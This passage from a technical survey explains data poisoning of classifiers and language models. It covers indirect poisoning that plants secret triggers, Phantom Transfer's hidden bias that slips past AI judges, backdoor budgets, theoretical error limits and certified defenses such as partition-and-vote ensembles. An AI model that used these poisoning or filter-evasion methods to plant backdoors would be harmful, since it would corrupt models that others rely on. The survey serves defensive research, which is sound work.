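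One response was to simulate the attacker during training. In Geiping and colleagues' method, called adversarial training, each training step splits a batch of data in two. A simulated attacker that knows the model's design, the training procedure and the defense alters one part to cause mistakes on the other, and the model then trains on both parts with their original labels. Geiping and colleagues report that the defense withstood adaptive attacks and worked against several kinds of poisoning. However, *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a later survey, concludes that this kind of training suits cases where the defender can anticipate the poisoning mechanism, and that it generalizes poorly to unseen or adaptive attacks. The defender also has to decide beforehand how much the attacker may alter each example, so the method still depends on assumptions about the attacker.

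Bal and colleagues adapted adversarial training to label poisoning. Their method, FLORAL, repeatedly finds the examples with the most influence on an SVM's decision boundary, flips the labels of a random few and updates the model. With 40 percent of the film-review labels flipped, it reached 86.4 percent accuracy, compared with 77.2 percent for RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on the same labels. But an ordinary SVM using features from RoBERTa reached 85.8 percent, so nearly all of the improvement came from using an SVM rather than from adversarial training. FLORAL's advantage over the ordinary SVM was larger on the synthetic dataset, at 76.8 percent against 71.7. The poisoned labels were fixed before training, and an attacker who knew about FLORAL would be a harder test. Bal and colleagues caution that FLORAL may perform differently against other attacks.

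### Poison that does not contain the target behavior

A filter can also look for the harmful behavior itself, such as a strange phrase followed by a dangerous command. This works only if the behavior appears in the training data. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can be taught a behavior that does not appear there, using a method called indirect data poisoning.

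Researchers wanted to make a language model give a secret response to a secret prompt, both random sequences of tokens. Training on any text moves the model's parameters in some direction, called the gradient. The researchers computed the direction that would teach the secret, then searched for other texts whose gradients pointed the same way. They mixed these texts into the pretraining data and left the secret out. The trained models had between 135 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Poison made up less than 0.005 percent of the tokens, or under 500,000 out of 10 billion for the largest model.

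The largest model learned the secrets so well that the probability of an unpoisoned model matching them by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. Its benchmark scores did not differ significantly from those of clean models. The method is meant to let dataset owners prove that someone trained on their data, but Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that others could use it to cause harm.

This attack requires knowing the model's tokenizer and architecture and training a similar model to craft the poison. The poison transferred between models of different sizes, but Bouaziz and colleagues did not test other tokenizers. The crafted texts are gibberish, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality, so ordinary curation would probably have removed them. However, they did not try to disguise the texts, so the classifier was tested only against a fixed attack, as outlier filters were in the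 reassuring tests before 2018.

A newer attack on fine-tuning data does look natural. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed one language model to answer ordinary prompts concisely and with a positive attitude toward a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They deleted every answer in which keyword searches or an AI judge found a trace of the target. One answer that remained converts 15 degrees Celsius to "59°". Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still began to name the target as their favorite. In one set of tests, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96 percent of the time and Gemma-4-12B only 6 percent, while models trained on clean answers never did.

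None of the 11 data-level defenses the researchers tried stopped the attack consistently, although some had stopped older attacks. One defense had another model paraphrase every answer. Another gave an AI judge a full description of the attack, but the attackers had already screened their data with the same judge model, so little remained for it to find. Even a classifier trained on labeled samples of the poison was only about 30 percent accurate at distinguishing clean data and four kinds of poison, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Any single answer seems to contain too little evidence of poisoning to justify removing it.

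*Phantom Transfer* left almost no trace, but it needed a large share of the data to be poisoned. Its main experiments used datasets in which every example was poisoned, and success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A contractor who writes a few hundred of two million fine-tuning examples could not expect much from this attack, but a supplier of an entire dataset could. *Winter Soldier* needed very little poison but left conspicuous text, so neither paper demonstrates an attack that is both small and hard to see. A defender still should not assume that none exists.

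### When the errors really are accidents

The only flaws in many datasets are typing slips and hard cases. If the bank's own staff mislabel 2 percent of messages at random, the formula gives a required number of examples about 9 percent higher than with perfect labels. Collecting a little more data is a much better response than discarding records or training against an imaginary attacker.

Noise methods can work even when errors are more common in some places than others. Under Massart noise, where harder messages can have higher error rates, the simple formula no longer holds, and two imperfect filters may be ranked in the wrong order. The correct filter still has the lowest expected disagreement with the labels, because each message is more likely to be labeled correctly than incorrectly. Noise methods can also handle most accidental damage to text, such as scanning errors in old documents,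 as long as the damage doesn't consistently affect one subject.

Defenses against attackers may also add little when the corruption is mild. Bal and colleagues compared seven methods on film reviews, including an ordinary SVM and an unmodified RoBERTa. All seven scored about 91 percent accuracy on clean labels and between 90.1 and 90.4 percent when 10 percent of the labels were flipped. These are averages over all reviews, so they would not show damage to one small group.

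To find out whether noise methods are appropriate, the bank has to check where the errors fall as well as how many there are. It can relabel a few messages from each group instead of one random sample of the whole dataset. In the example with a million messages, relabeling ten parcel scams would turn up about six wrong labels. But the bank must think of parcel scams as a group before it looks, and the attacker can choose a group that nobody has thought of.

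## What worst-case assumptions cost in accuracy and computation

The bank can't check groups it hasn't thought of, but it could ask for a guarantee against every attack within a given budget, whichever group the attacker picks. But once malicious noise reaches a certain rate, no amount of data or computing power can bring the guaranteed error down to the level the bank wants. Even below that rate, there may be a good filter that no known algorithm can find in a reasonable time.

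### Why 4.8 percent malicious noise rules out a 5 percent error

Kearns and Li proved the limit on malicious noise mentioned earlier, a rate of ε/(1 + ε) for a target error of ε. Their technique, called induced distributions, constructs two situations that require different answers but produce the same training data. Diochnos gives a version of the proof that needs only two kinds of input.

Suppose 95 percent of the bank's messages are account notices, which are always genuine, and 5 percent are parcel notices, which are either all genuine or all fraud. The bank has to learn which from its data. It wants an error below 5 percent, and a filter that misjudges parcel notices has an error of at least 5 percent, so the bank's filter must get them right.

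The attacker can replace each example with probability 1/21, or about 4.8 percent, and always substitutes a mislabeled parcel notice. Out of 21,000 messages, the attacker replaces 1,000 on average. Of the remaining 20,000, another 1,000, or 5 percent, are correctly labeled parcel notices.

| Training examples | If parcel notices are genuine | If parcel notices are fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Account notices labeled genuine | 19,000 | 19,000 |
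| Parcel notices labeled genuine | 1,000, all honest | 1,000, all from the attacker |
| Parcel notices labeled fraud | 1,000, all from the attacker | 1,000, all honest |

The bank sees only the totals, which are the same in both columns. The whole distribution of the training data is also the same, so any learner has the same chance of producing a given filter in both situations. A learner that produces the right filter 99 percent of the time when parcel notices are genuine therefore produces the wrong one 99 percent of the time when they are fraud.

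In general, honest parcel notices make up a share (1 − η)ε of the data and false ones a share η. These shares are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). An attacker with a higher noise rate can use the surplus to submit honest examples, so the limit still applies. More data doesn't help, because a larger sample contains the two labels in the same proportions. The proof needs only two candidate rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, and almost any useful family of rules contains such a pair.

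When the noise rate is just below the limit, learning is possible but needs a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that if the noise rate is Δ below the limit, the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. The d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the family can label in every possible way. With ε at 5 percent, reducing Δ from 1 percentage point to 0.1 raises the first term from 500 to 50,000.

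### Randomized answers and nasty noise

The proof assumes that the filter always gives the same answer to the same message. A filter that blocks each parcel notice with probability one half is wrong on 2.5 percent of messages on average, whether parcel notices are genuine or not. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) proved that, in general, randomizing answers halves the lowest error a learner can guarantee under malicious noise at rate η, which is η/(1 − η) with fixed answers. With randomized answers, a 5 percent error target becomes unreachable only when the noise rate reaches about 9.1 percent.

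Nasty noise allows more damage than malicious noise. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced the nasty attacker in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999) and found that a learner with fixed answers cannot guarantee an error below 2η. Suppose parcel notices make up 10 percent of the messages and the attacker can corrupt 5 percent. The attacker relabels half of the parcel notices, and the bank again sees equal numbers of each label. A malicious attacker has to add one false notice for every honest one. A nasty attacker removes an honest label and adds a false one with each change, so the same budget can cause about twice as much error.

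The table shows the lowest error a learner can guarantee when η is 5 percent, based on the limits in Blanc. With enough data, a learner can get arbitrarily close to these figures.

| Attacker | Fixed answers | Randomized answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Nasty noise, labels only | 10% | 5% |
| Nasty noise | 10% | 7.5%, or 5% if the learner knows the distribution of inputs |

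Knowing the distribution of inputs helps because the learner can notice when the attacker has changed how common each kind of message is. The bank would need only a large enough set of unlabeled messages that the attacker could not tamper with, not a full description of the distribution. However, Blanc leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can use this knowledge. If no single input is common, a fixed rule can do about as well as one that randomizes its answers.

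Despite these limits, preparing for an attacker doesn't have to make a filter worse on clean data. ERM, which picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples, already reaches the best guaranteed error for fixed answers under all three models. The worst-case assumption does weaken what the bank can promise. If the bank allows for 5 percent nasty noise, it can't guarantee an error below 10 percent with fixed answers, even if nobody ever attacks.

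A low limit on average error also does not protect small groups. The filter that passed every parcel scam after 0.05 percent of the labels were flipped had an error of 0.08 percent, within the 2η limit of 0.1 percent.

### When the attacker knows the target

An attacker who knows which message the filter will face can spend the whole budget on it. If some rule in the family is always correct, the lowest guaranteed error is proportional to dη, where d is again the VC dimension. Chornomaz and colleagues settled the agnostic case, where even the best rule makes mistakes, by showing that the unavoidable excess over the best rule's error is about √(dη), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With d = 1 and η = 1 percent, this excess is roughly 10 percentage points, compared with an error of roughly 1 percent when a perfect rule exists.

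The agnostic rate requires a randomized learner. Suppose one kind of message is fraud exactly half the time, so no filter can do better than a 50 percent error on it. The bank's filter predicts the majority label among 10,000 labeled examples of this kind. Usually, between about 4,900 and 5,100 of them are labeled fraud. An attacker who knows the next message's true label can relabel up to 200 examples, or 2 percent, to make the opposite label the majority, so the filter is wrong almost every time.

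Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this by choosing a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's training errors rise. The probabilities change gradually as training examples are altered, so a limited number of alterations has a limited effect.

Some excess error remains for any learner. As the true share of fraud rises from about √η below one half to about √η above it, a learner that does well on clean data must switch from usually answering "genuine" to usually answering "fraud". The attacker can shift the apparent share by η, and it takes about 1/√η shifts of that size to cross this range. At least one of them must change how often the learner answers "fraud" by about √η, and the attacker can choose a distribution where that shift occurs.

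### How hard it is to find a good linear filter

So far the learner has had unlimited computing time. Blanc and colleagues point out that a brute-force search through every rule in a learnable family achieves an error proportional to η under both malicious and nasty noise. But such a search can take exponentially long. Researchers call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as the square or cube of the number of features.

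The standard test case is the halfspace, a classifier that gives each feature of an input a weight, adds up the weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A simple spam filter might work this way, with words as the features. Efficient algorithms can find a halfspace that fits all the labels if one exists, and they can still learn halfspaces to any desired accuracy when the labels have random classification noise.

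Under Massart noise, where each input has its own probability of a wrong label, the guarantee is weaker. Diochnos describes an efficient algorithm that works for every distribution of inputs and achieves an error of at most η + ε, and calls it a major breakthrough. Here η is the highest probability of a wrong label for any input, and the error is measured against the noisy labels.

The algorithm's guarantee can be far from the best possible result. Suppose annotators mislabel 40 percent of a group of confusing messages that makes up 1 percent of the data, and label everything else correctly. The correct filter disagrees with 0.4 percent of the labels, but the guarantee allows the algorithm's filter to disagree with up to slightly over 40 percent. The algorithm may do much better in practice. Known lower bounds suggest that no efficient algorithm can offer a much better guarantee for every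 distribution.

Agnostic noise is harder still, because the attacker can concentrate wrong labels on chosen inputs without having to keep the error rate for each input below one half. Diochnos notes that even learning monomials using halfspaces is NP-hard here. A monomial is a rule such as "fraud if the message contains a link, a deadline and a request for payment". Even if some monomial fits 99 percent of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that fits 51 percent, only slightly more than the roughly 50 percent that random guessing would fit.

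"Hard" means something different in each of these results. An NP-hardness result rules out an efficient algorithm only if P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven claim that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved efficiently. The result for monomials also applies only to algorithms that must output a halfspace, so an efficient learner that outputs another kind of rule might still exist.

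Some lower bounds for Massart noise instead apply to statistical query algorithms, which use only estimated averages over the data. These bounds need no unproven assumption but leave out some algorithms. For instance, statistical query algorithms can't efficiently learn parity rules, which check whether a hidden set of positions in a string contains an even number of ones, but with clean labels an ordinary algorithm can find the hidden set by solving equations. Other lower bounds for Massart noise cover all efficient algorithms but assume that learning with errors, a problem used in cryptography, is very hard to solve.

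| Task | Algorithms ruled out | Inputs | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic noise: do noticeably better than guessing | Efficient ones that output a halfspace | Worst-case distribution | P ≠ NP |
| Massart noise: guarantee an error well below η | Efficient statistical query algorithms | Worst-case distribution | None |
| Massart noise: guarantee an error below a constant fraction of η | All efficient algorithms | Worst-case distribution | Learning with errors is very hard |

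Nasty noise can make learning hard even when the inputs are simple. Blanc and colleagues proved this for inputs drawn uniformly from all strings of a given length, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. For any ratio, say 100, they can construct a family of artificial rules that an efficient algorithm learns to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η. Under nasty noise at one hundredth of that rate, no efficient algorithm reaches even 51 percent accuracy on those rules.

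The gap shrinks for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, such as two identical messages with opposite labels. If such an algorithm handles malicious noise at rate η, an efficient learner can handle nasty noise at just under η/2. An algorithm that uses contradictions can infer that a malicious attacker wrote at least one of the two messages. A nasty attacker can avoid leaving a contradiction by overwriting the honest copy.

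Efficient protection is also available in many cases. Any efficient learner that needs m clean examples and works for every distribution can be converted to withstand malicious noise at a rate of order (log m)/m, and Blanc and colleagues' results extend this to nasty noise. For m = 10,000, that rate is on the order of 0.1 percent, far below the 4.8 percent at which achieving 5 percent error becomes impossible. Bshouty and colleagues also showed that a fairly wide family of rule classes can be learned efficiently under nasty noise, so the worst cases are weak evidence about any particular class, which has to be studied on its own.

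The difficulty of one method also doesn't make the whole task hard. Diochnos shows that ERM is NP-hard for monotone conjunctions, which are monomials without "not" conditions. An efficient algorithm can still learn these rules under random classification noise by using statistics to discard irrelevant conditions.

### Estimating an average despite a strong attacker

An efficient algorithm can estimate an average even under strong contamination, in which the attacker inspects the sample and alters any share η of it. Suppose the bank records 1,000 numerical features for each message and wants the average of each feature. The ordinary average is useless here because a single extreme example can move it any distance.

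Taking the median of each feature works better, but the small errors add up. If the clean features follow independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the attacker can shift each median by about η, for a combined distance of about η√d across d features. When η is 1 percent, that distance is about 0.3 for 1,000 features and 10 for a million.

Better algorithms use the fact that an attacker can't move the average far without increasing the variance. Suppose the clean data has a variance of at most 1 in every direction, and the attacker's 1 percent of examples moves the average by 0.5 in some direction. Those examples must lie about 50 units away on average, so they add about 0.01 × 50² = 25 to the variance in that direction.

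The algorithm finds the direction with the largest variance, removes or gives less weight to the most extreme examples along it, and repeats until no direction has an unusually large variance. Standard linear algebra finds that direction efficiently. If a fraction η of the examples is poisoned and they shift the mean by s, they add about s²/η to the variance. Once the variance is back to normal, s can be no more than a constant times √η (0.1 when η is 1 percent), however many features there are.

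No algorithm can do much better if the only assumption is that the variance is bounded. If 1 percent of the data sits 10 units from the rest, that cluster adds about 1 to the variance and 0.1 to the average. The data looks the same whether the cluster is genuine or the attacker's work, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. Stronger assumptions about the data reduce the error. For normal data with a known variance, efficient algorithms achieve an error of order η√log(1/η), which is about 0.02 when η is 1 percent.

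This method resembles the outlier filters that Koh and colleagues broke, but it comes with a proof that the examples it keeps can't move the average far. The proof depends on the variance bound, so the bank needs a reason to believe that clean data satisfies it. The proof also covers only the average, so a model trained on the remaining messages could still learn a backdoor.

### Measuring how many label flips a dataset can withstand

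The bank could try to measure how vulnerable its own dataset is instead of relying on a general guarantee. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) is about an attacker who can only change labels and wants a particular answer for one test input. It defines robustness as the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits every label and gives the attacker's answer.

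Gupta and colleagues proved that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard but a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Their proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which is to find a small set of points in a network that touches every link. They turn each point and each link into a training example so that the fewest label flips correspond to the smallest such set. An efficient way to measure robustness would therefore also solve vertex cover, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

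They compute two bounds instead. For the lower bound, they split the dataset into small parts, find the exact minimum for each part and add up the results. This works because any classifier that achieves the attacker's goal on the whole dataset also achieves it on each part. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test input with the attacker's label, train a classifier and count how many of the original examples it gets wrong, since flipping those examples' labels makes the classifier fit the data.

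Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1 percent of the training examples, for handwritten digits, to 31 percent, for loan applications. In one case, changing two labels made a linear classifier misclassify a "0" as a "4". The lower bounds were much less informative, averaging below one flip in 11 of the 15 datasets. For a census dataset with about 80,000 training examples, the average lower bound was 87 flips and the average upper bound about 2,500. The lower bound exceeded 500 for 5 percent of the test inputs, but its median was zero.

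Even a high robustness number doesn't prove that a dataset is safe, because the definition requires the classifier to fit every label. Suppose the best linear classifier gets 400 training examples wrong and the best one that gives the attacker's answer gets 420 wrong, so the robustness is 420. Flipping 11 well-chosen labels would raise the first classifier's errors to 411 and lower the second's to 409, and ERM could then select the second. Some of the 31 percent for loan applications may therefore be due to how poorly linear classifiers fit that data.

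The upper bound can be misleading in the other direction, because training may not produce the classifier the attacker wants. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels they had identified, the trained models gave the attacker's answer at least 97 percent of the time on film reviews but only 17 percent on handwritten digits.

### What the theorems imply for real systems

Real data is usually easier to learn from than the distributions in these proofs. In the parcel-notice example, the bank has only the poisoned labels to determine whether parcel notices are fraud. A real scam might contain a suspicious link that the filter has learned to recognize from other kinds of fraud. The bank could then do much better than the Kearns–Li limit.

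But some groups of inputs have little in common with the rest of the data, such as a new kind of fraud or a rarely discussed person. To poison such a group, an attacker needs only about as many false examples as the group has honest ones. A trigger phrase that nobody else uses has no honest examples to match, which helps explain why a tiny share of poisoned data can be enough for a backdoor.

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In many worst-case proofs, the hard distribution changes with the sample size, so a learner might still do well on any fixed distribution given enough data. Chornomaz and colleagues ruled this out for targeted poisoning in the agnostic setting by showing that, for each learner, there is a single distribution on which the excess error returns to about √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

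Kearns and Li's lower bound would still hold if the attacker had only an ordinary laptop. Another objection to these models is that the attacker is unrealistically powerful, since Kearns and Li allow unlimited computing power and access to the entire history of the learner's computation. But their bound hardly uses either, because the attacker only has to submit parcel notices with the wrong label, which anyone with a template could do.

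Computational hardness can favor the attacker. Finding the smallest set of labels to flip is hard for both sides, but the attacker needs only one set that works and fits the budget. Gupta and colleagues computed an upper bound on the size of the smallest set, along with the labels to flip, in under two minutes per test input on average. The defender needs a lower bound to know that no smaller set works, and their lower bounds were often close to zero. Computing these flips still requires access to the training data, which many real attackers lack.

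The theorems are least informative about large neural networks. The targeted-poisoning rate stops being informative once the VC dimension d reaches about 1/η, which is 1,000 for a budget η of 0.1 percent, and a large network's VC dimension is far higher. This doesn't show that a targeted attack would succeed against a particular network trained on ordinary data. Worst-case hardness is an equally poor guide to whether training will work. Finding the best parameters for a neural network is hard in the worst case, yet developers routinely train useful networks.

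The argument from identical data does apply to any kind of model. If two different truths would produce the same training data, no architecture, training method or amount of computation can tell them apart. The developer needs information that the attacker could not influence. In the bank's simplified example, where all parcel notices are alike, confirming a single notice with the delivery company would be enough. Real groups are more varied and would need more checks, but a small set of verified examples can still be enough to settle a question when thousands of unverified labels are not.

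## Certified defenses: how many poisoned examples they cover and at what cost

A filter can meet a guarantee about average error and still get every message of one kind wrong. A certified defense makes a guarantee about each decision separately. When a message arrives, the bank's filter decides whether to block it and reports a certified budget, say 19. If an attacker corrupted at most 19 training examples, the filter would have made the same decision without the attack.

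This guarantee requires no assumption about how messages are distributed, and it holds even if the training data is already poisoned. The guaranteed decision can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model gets right with a certified budget of at least a given size.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Many certified defenses build on *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a method designed for classifiers. A hash function turns each training example's content into a number, which determines which of several groups, called shards, the example goes into. The developer trains a separate model on each shard. The models then vote on each new input, and the most common answer wins.

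The hash has to depend only on the example itself. If the bank assigned messages to shards in rotation, an attacker could add one message at the start and push every later message into a different shard. With a hash, adding or deleting a message changes only one shard. Levine and Feizi also sort each shard and fix the random seed, so the same shard always produces the same model.

At worst, changing one shard moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Let V1 be the winner's votes and V2 the runner-up's. After k changes, the winner still has at least V1 − k votes and the runner-up has at most V2 + k. The winner is certain to stay ahead if V1 − k is larger than V2 + k, which for whole numbers means

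V1 − V2 ≥ 2k + 1

Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 to block a message as fraud. The certified budget is 19, because 19 changed votes would still leave a 51–49 majority, while 20 could produce a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the class with the lower number, so their certificate would be 20 if "fraud" had the lower number and 19 otherwise.

The budget counts additions and deletions. Replacing a message counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the old and new versions may belong to different shards. A budget of 19 therefore covers 19 new messages from an attacker who can only add data, but only 9 messages that an attacker overwrites. Changing a label also counts as two changes if the hash includes the label.

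The same certificate can cover backdoors, which guarantees about average error barely capture. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data. The bank doesn't need to know the trigger, because it counts the votes on whatever message arrives.

### Early results on images

Researchers first tested the method on small image datasets. The table shows the poisoning budgets that Levine and Feizi could certify for at least half of the test images.

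| Dataset | Additions or deletions | Label flips only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 9 | Over 300 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 20 | 176 |

The last column is for an attacker who can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn from all the images and take only the labels from its own shard. On MNIST, this version still classified over 93 percent of test images correctly, while an earlier certified defense against label flips stayed below 60 percent. On CIFAR-10, assuming this weaker attacker increased the certified budget more than thirtyfold.

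*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that the original method's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is more than 46 percent for 10 poisoned images and about 34 percent for 20. Twenty images are 0.04 percent of the training set.

The refined method cuts the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models. A poisoned example then reaches more models, but there are more models in total, so the share it reaches is the same. Some of those models may already have been voting for the runner-up, in which case the attacker gains nothing by corrupting them. The original method has to assume that every corrupted model had been voting for the winner. The refinement raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, with the same accuracy on clean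 data.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get an input right, a dataset of N examples can withstand only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Splitting the data into shards of about n examples, training a model on each, and having the models vote already comes within a constant factor of this limit, provided each model learns from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is true, better ways of voting can't help much, and large improvements have to come from models that learn from less data or from assuming a weaker attacker.

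### Why 250 documents require 501 shards

Suppose the developer with 260 billion tokens wants a certificate against 250 added documents, which were enough for a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The gap in votes between winner and runner-up can't exceed the number of models, even if all the models agree, so the developer needs at least 2 × 250 + 1 = 501 shards, each with about 0.5 billion tokens.

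At 20 tokens per parameter, a shard of that size suits a model with 26 million parameters, about 1/500 of the planned 13 billion. The developer could instead train 501 full-size models for about the same total computation as one ordinary run, but each would be trained on only 0.04 tokens per parameter. Each answer would also take 501 times as much computation as one from a single full-size model.

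These figures assume unanimous votes. If some models vote for the runner-up, the developer needs more shards:

| Share of models voting for the winner | Shards needed | Tokens per shard |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 501 | 519 million |
| 80% | 835 | 311 million |
| 60% | 2,505 | 104 million |

Smaller shards produce weaker models, which tend to agree less, so the number of shards needed rises again. Agreement is even harder to reach with language models, because several words can often continue a sentence equally well. A budget of 155,000 documents, the larger of the two considered earlier for this developer, would require more than 310,000 shards of roughly 1,000 web pages each, and 1,000 pages are too few to train a useful language model.

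The certificate's budget also applies to documents after curation. If the developer repeats a high-quality page seven times, the identical copies share a hash and affect only one shard. But if a poisoned page causes the deduplication step to discard a clean one, that page uses two units of the budget, one for its own addition and one for the removal.

### Certificates for fine-tuned language models

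A developer can avoid these tiny pretraining sets by splitting only the fine-tuning data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) does this with a method called Targeted Partition Aggregation.

Text is harder to certify than a single label because each token depends on the ones before it. A certificate for the tenth token doesn't hold if an attacker can change the first. Ghitu and Wicker therefore calculate a budget for each token in turn and use the smallest as the budget for the whole passage.

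They also distinguish two guarantees. Stability means no token of the answer changes. Validity means the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output, although the answer may change in other ways.

Validity can hold against many more changes than stability. Suppose 100 models choose a tool for an AI agent, and 50 vote for a web search, 45 for a database lookup and 5 for a money transfer. The search leads by 5 votes, so the choice is stable against only 2 changed votes. The transfer has to overtake both leaders to win, which takes 29 changes. Moving 17 votes from the search and 12 from the lookup leaves 33, 33 and 34. Validity therefore holds against 28 changes.

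Ghitu and Wicker tested tool use with 50,000 fine-tuning examples split into 500 shards of 100. For each shard, they fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, by training a small set of added parameters. They counted every valid tool call other than the ensemble's own as harmful. For the median request, the certificate covered 249 changes, or 0.5 percent of the dataset. Since 249 is the most that 500 shards allow, nearly all the models must have agreed.

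The ensemble chose the correct tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker did not report the accuracy of one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much the splitting reduced accuracy. Their definition also counts additions and deletions, so 249 changes may amount to only 124 replaced examples.

The time to answer a request rose from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds on one graphics processor. Running all the models in parallel would remove the delay but require enough hardware for 500 models at once. A version that trained only the last three layers was about six times faster, but its median budget fell to 163 changes and its accuracy to 54 percent.

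This certificate covers only fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining would be in every copy and could corrupt all 500 votes.

A second set of tests covered training on human preferences, using three models of about 1 to 4 billion parameters and data split into 20 shards. Twenty shards can certify at most 9 changes, far fewer than the roughly 150 preference pairs that one rater might produce in a few days. For more than 90 percent of prompts, an attacker limited to 9 changes could not force the first token of a known unsafe answer.

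That figure assumes the attacker wants to affect many prompts. It comes from a collective certificate, which bounds how many prompts in a batch the same 9 changes could affect. When Ghitu and Wicker certified each prompt separately, the figure was between 26 and 55 percent, depending on the model. An attacker who cares about one particular prompt can use all 9 changes on it, so these lower figures apply to that attacker.

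Stability was harder to certify. With ordinary voting and 9 changes, the first token was stable for 10 to 46 percent of prompts. Adding a run-off vote between the leading candidates raised this share to between 42 and 62 percent, but the stable part of an answer still averaged about one token.

Ghitu and Wicker also tried an actual attack, poisoning 10 percent of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a chosen company, politician or topic. The attack succeeded 40 to 48 percent of the time against a single model in the cases where it worked best, but less than 6 percent of the time against the ensemble of 20 models in every case.

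This result is encouraging but doesn't confirm the certificate, because the attack poisoned 10 percent of the data, far more than the 9 changes the certificate covers. Voting may not explain the whole improvement either. The 20 voting models trained for 250 steps each and the single model for 5,000, so each voting model had less opportunity to learn the backdoor. The attack also wasn't designed to defeat an ensemble. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

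### Other routes to a guarantee

Voting requires many models because it treats each one as a black box. Another approach is to analyze the training process itself. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for every parameter that contains all the values an attacker within the budget could produce, and updates these ranges at each training step. If every model within the final ranges gives the same answer, that answer is certified.

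This approach needs only one model and doesn't split the data. But the ranges also include combinations of values that no attack could produce, and each step starts from the already widened ranges of the previous step. The resulting guarantees are valid but may be too weak to be useful.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoid this looseness in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* by writing the whole training run and the attacker's choices as a single optimization problem. Solving it gives both the most damaging attack and an exact guarantee. They did this for linear models with 80 to 320 training examples. On a dataset of 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst label-flipping attack only when the attacker could flip fewer than 6 labels. For 6 or more flips, it still gave a valid but looser guarantee.

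Existing methods based on parameter ranges certified 0 percent accuracy in the same tests. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, where each example has a large effect on training. The exact method doesn't change training, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but its guarantee applies only to one starting point and one order of the data.

Randomized smoothing, a third approach, trains many models on randomly altered versions of the data and has them vote on each answer. In the simplest version, each model gets a small random sample. Suppose 250 of 60,000 examples are poisoned and each model trains on 100 examples. About 66 percent of the models will have no poisoned examples in their samples, so the attack can change at most about 34 percent of the votes. An answer that had 90 percent of the votes before the attack would still win by at least about 56 to 44.

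*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random samples with random noise in the images and labels. It uses f-divergences, which measure how different two probability distributions are, to bound how far an attack can shift the votes. The attacker has separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the change to each image, the change to each label and the size of the trigger in the test image.

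On a version of MNIST with only the digits 1 and 7, a defense that combines sampling with added noise certified more than 45 percent accuracy against a backdoor attack that altered 2 percent of the training images. An earlier method that added noise without sampling could not certify useful accuracy when more than 0.5 percent were altered. The newer defense's guarantees hold with 99.9 percent confidence and required training 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

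*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) describes a defense against an attacker who makes nearly invisible changes to correctly labeled images. The defense adds noise to the training images, then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into pictures. This tends to erase the attacker's changes as well.

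Training 10,000 CIFAR-10 models this way took 1.7 days of processor time. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 92 down to 58 percent, depending on the amount of noise. Even a single model trained on cleaned images resisted known attacks well, with the defense cutting the success rates of seven attacks to between 0 and 16 percent. But a single model has no certificate, so this evidence is only experimental.

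| Method | Largest test described above | Certified budget | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition and vote | Small photographs | 9 additions or deletions for half the images | Each model sees a fraction of the data |
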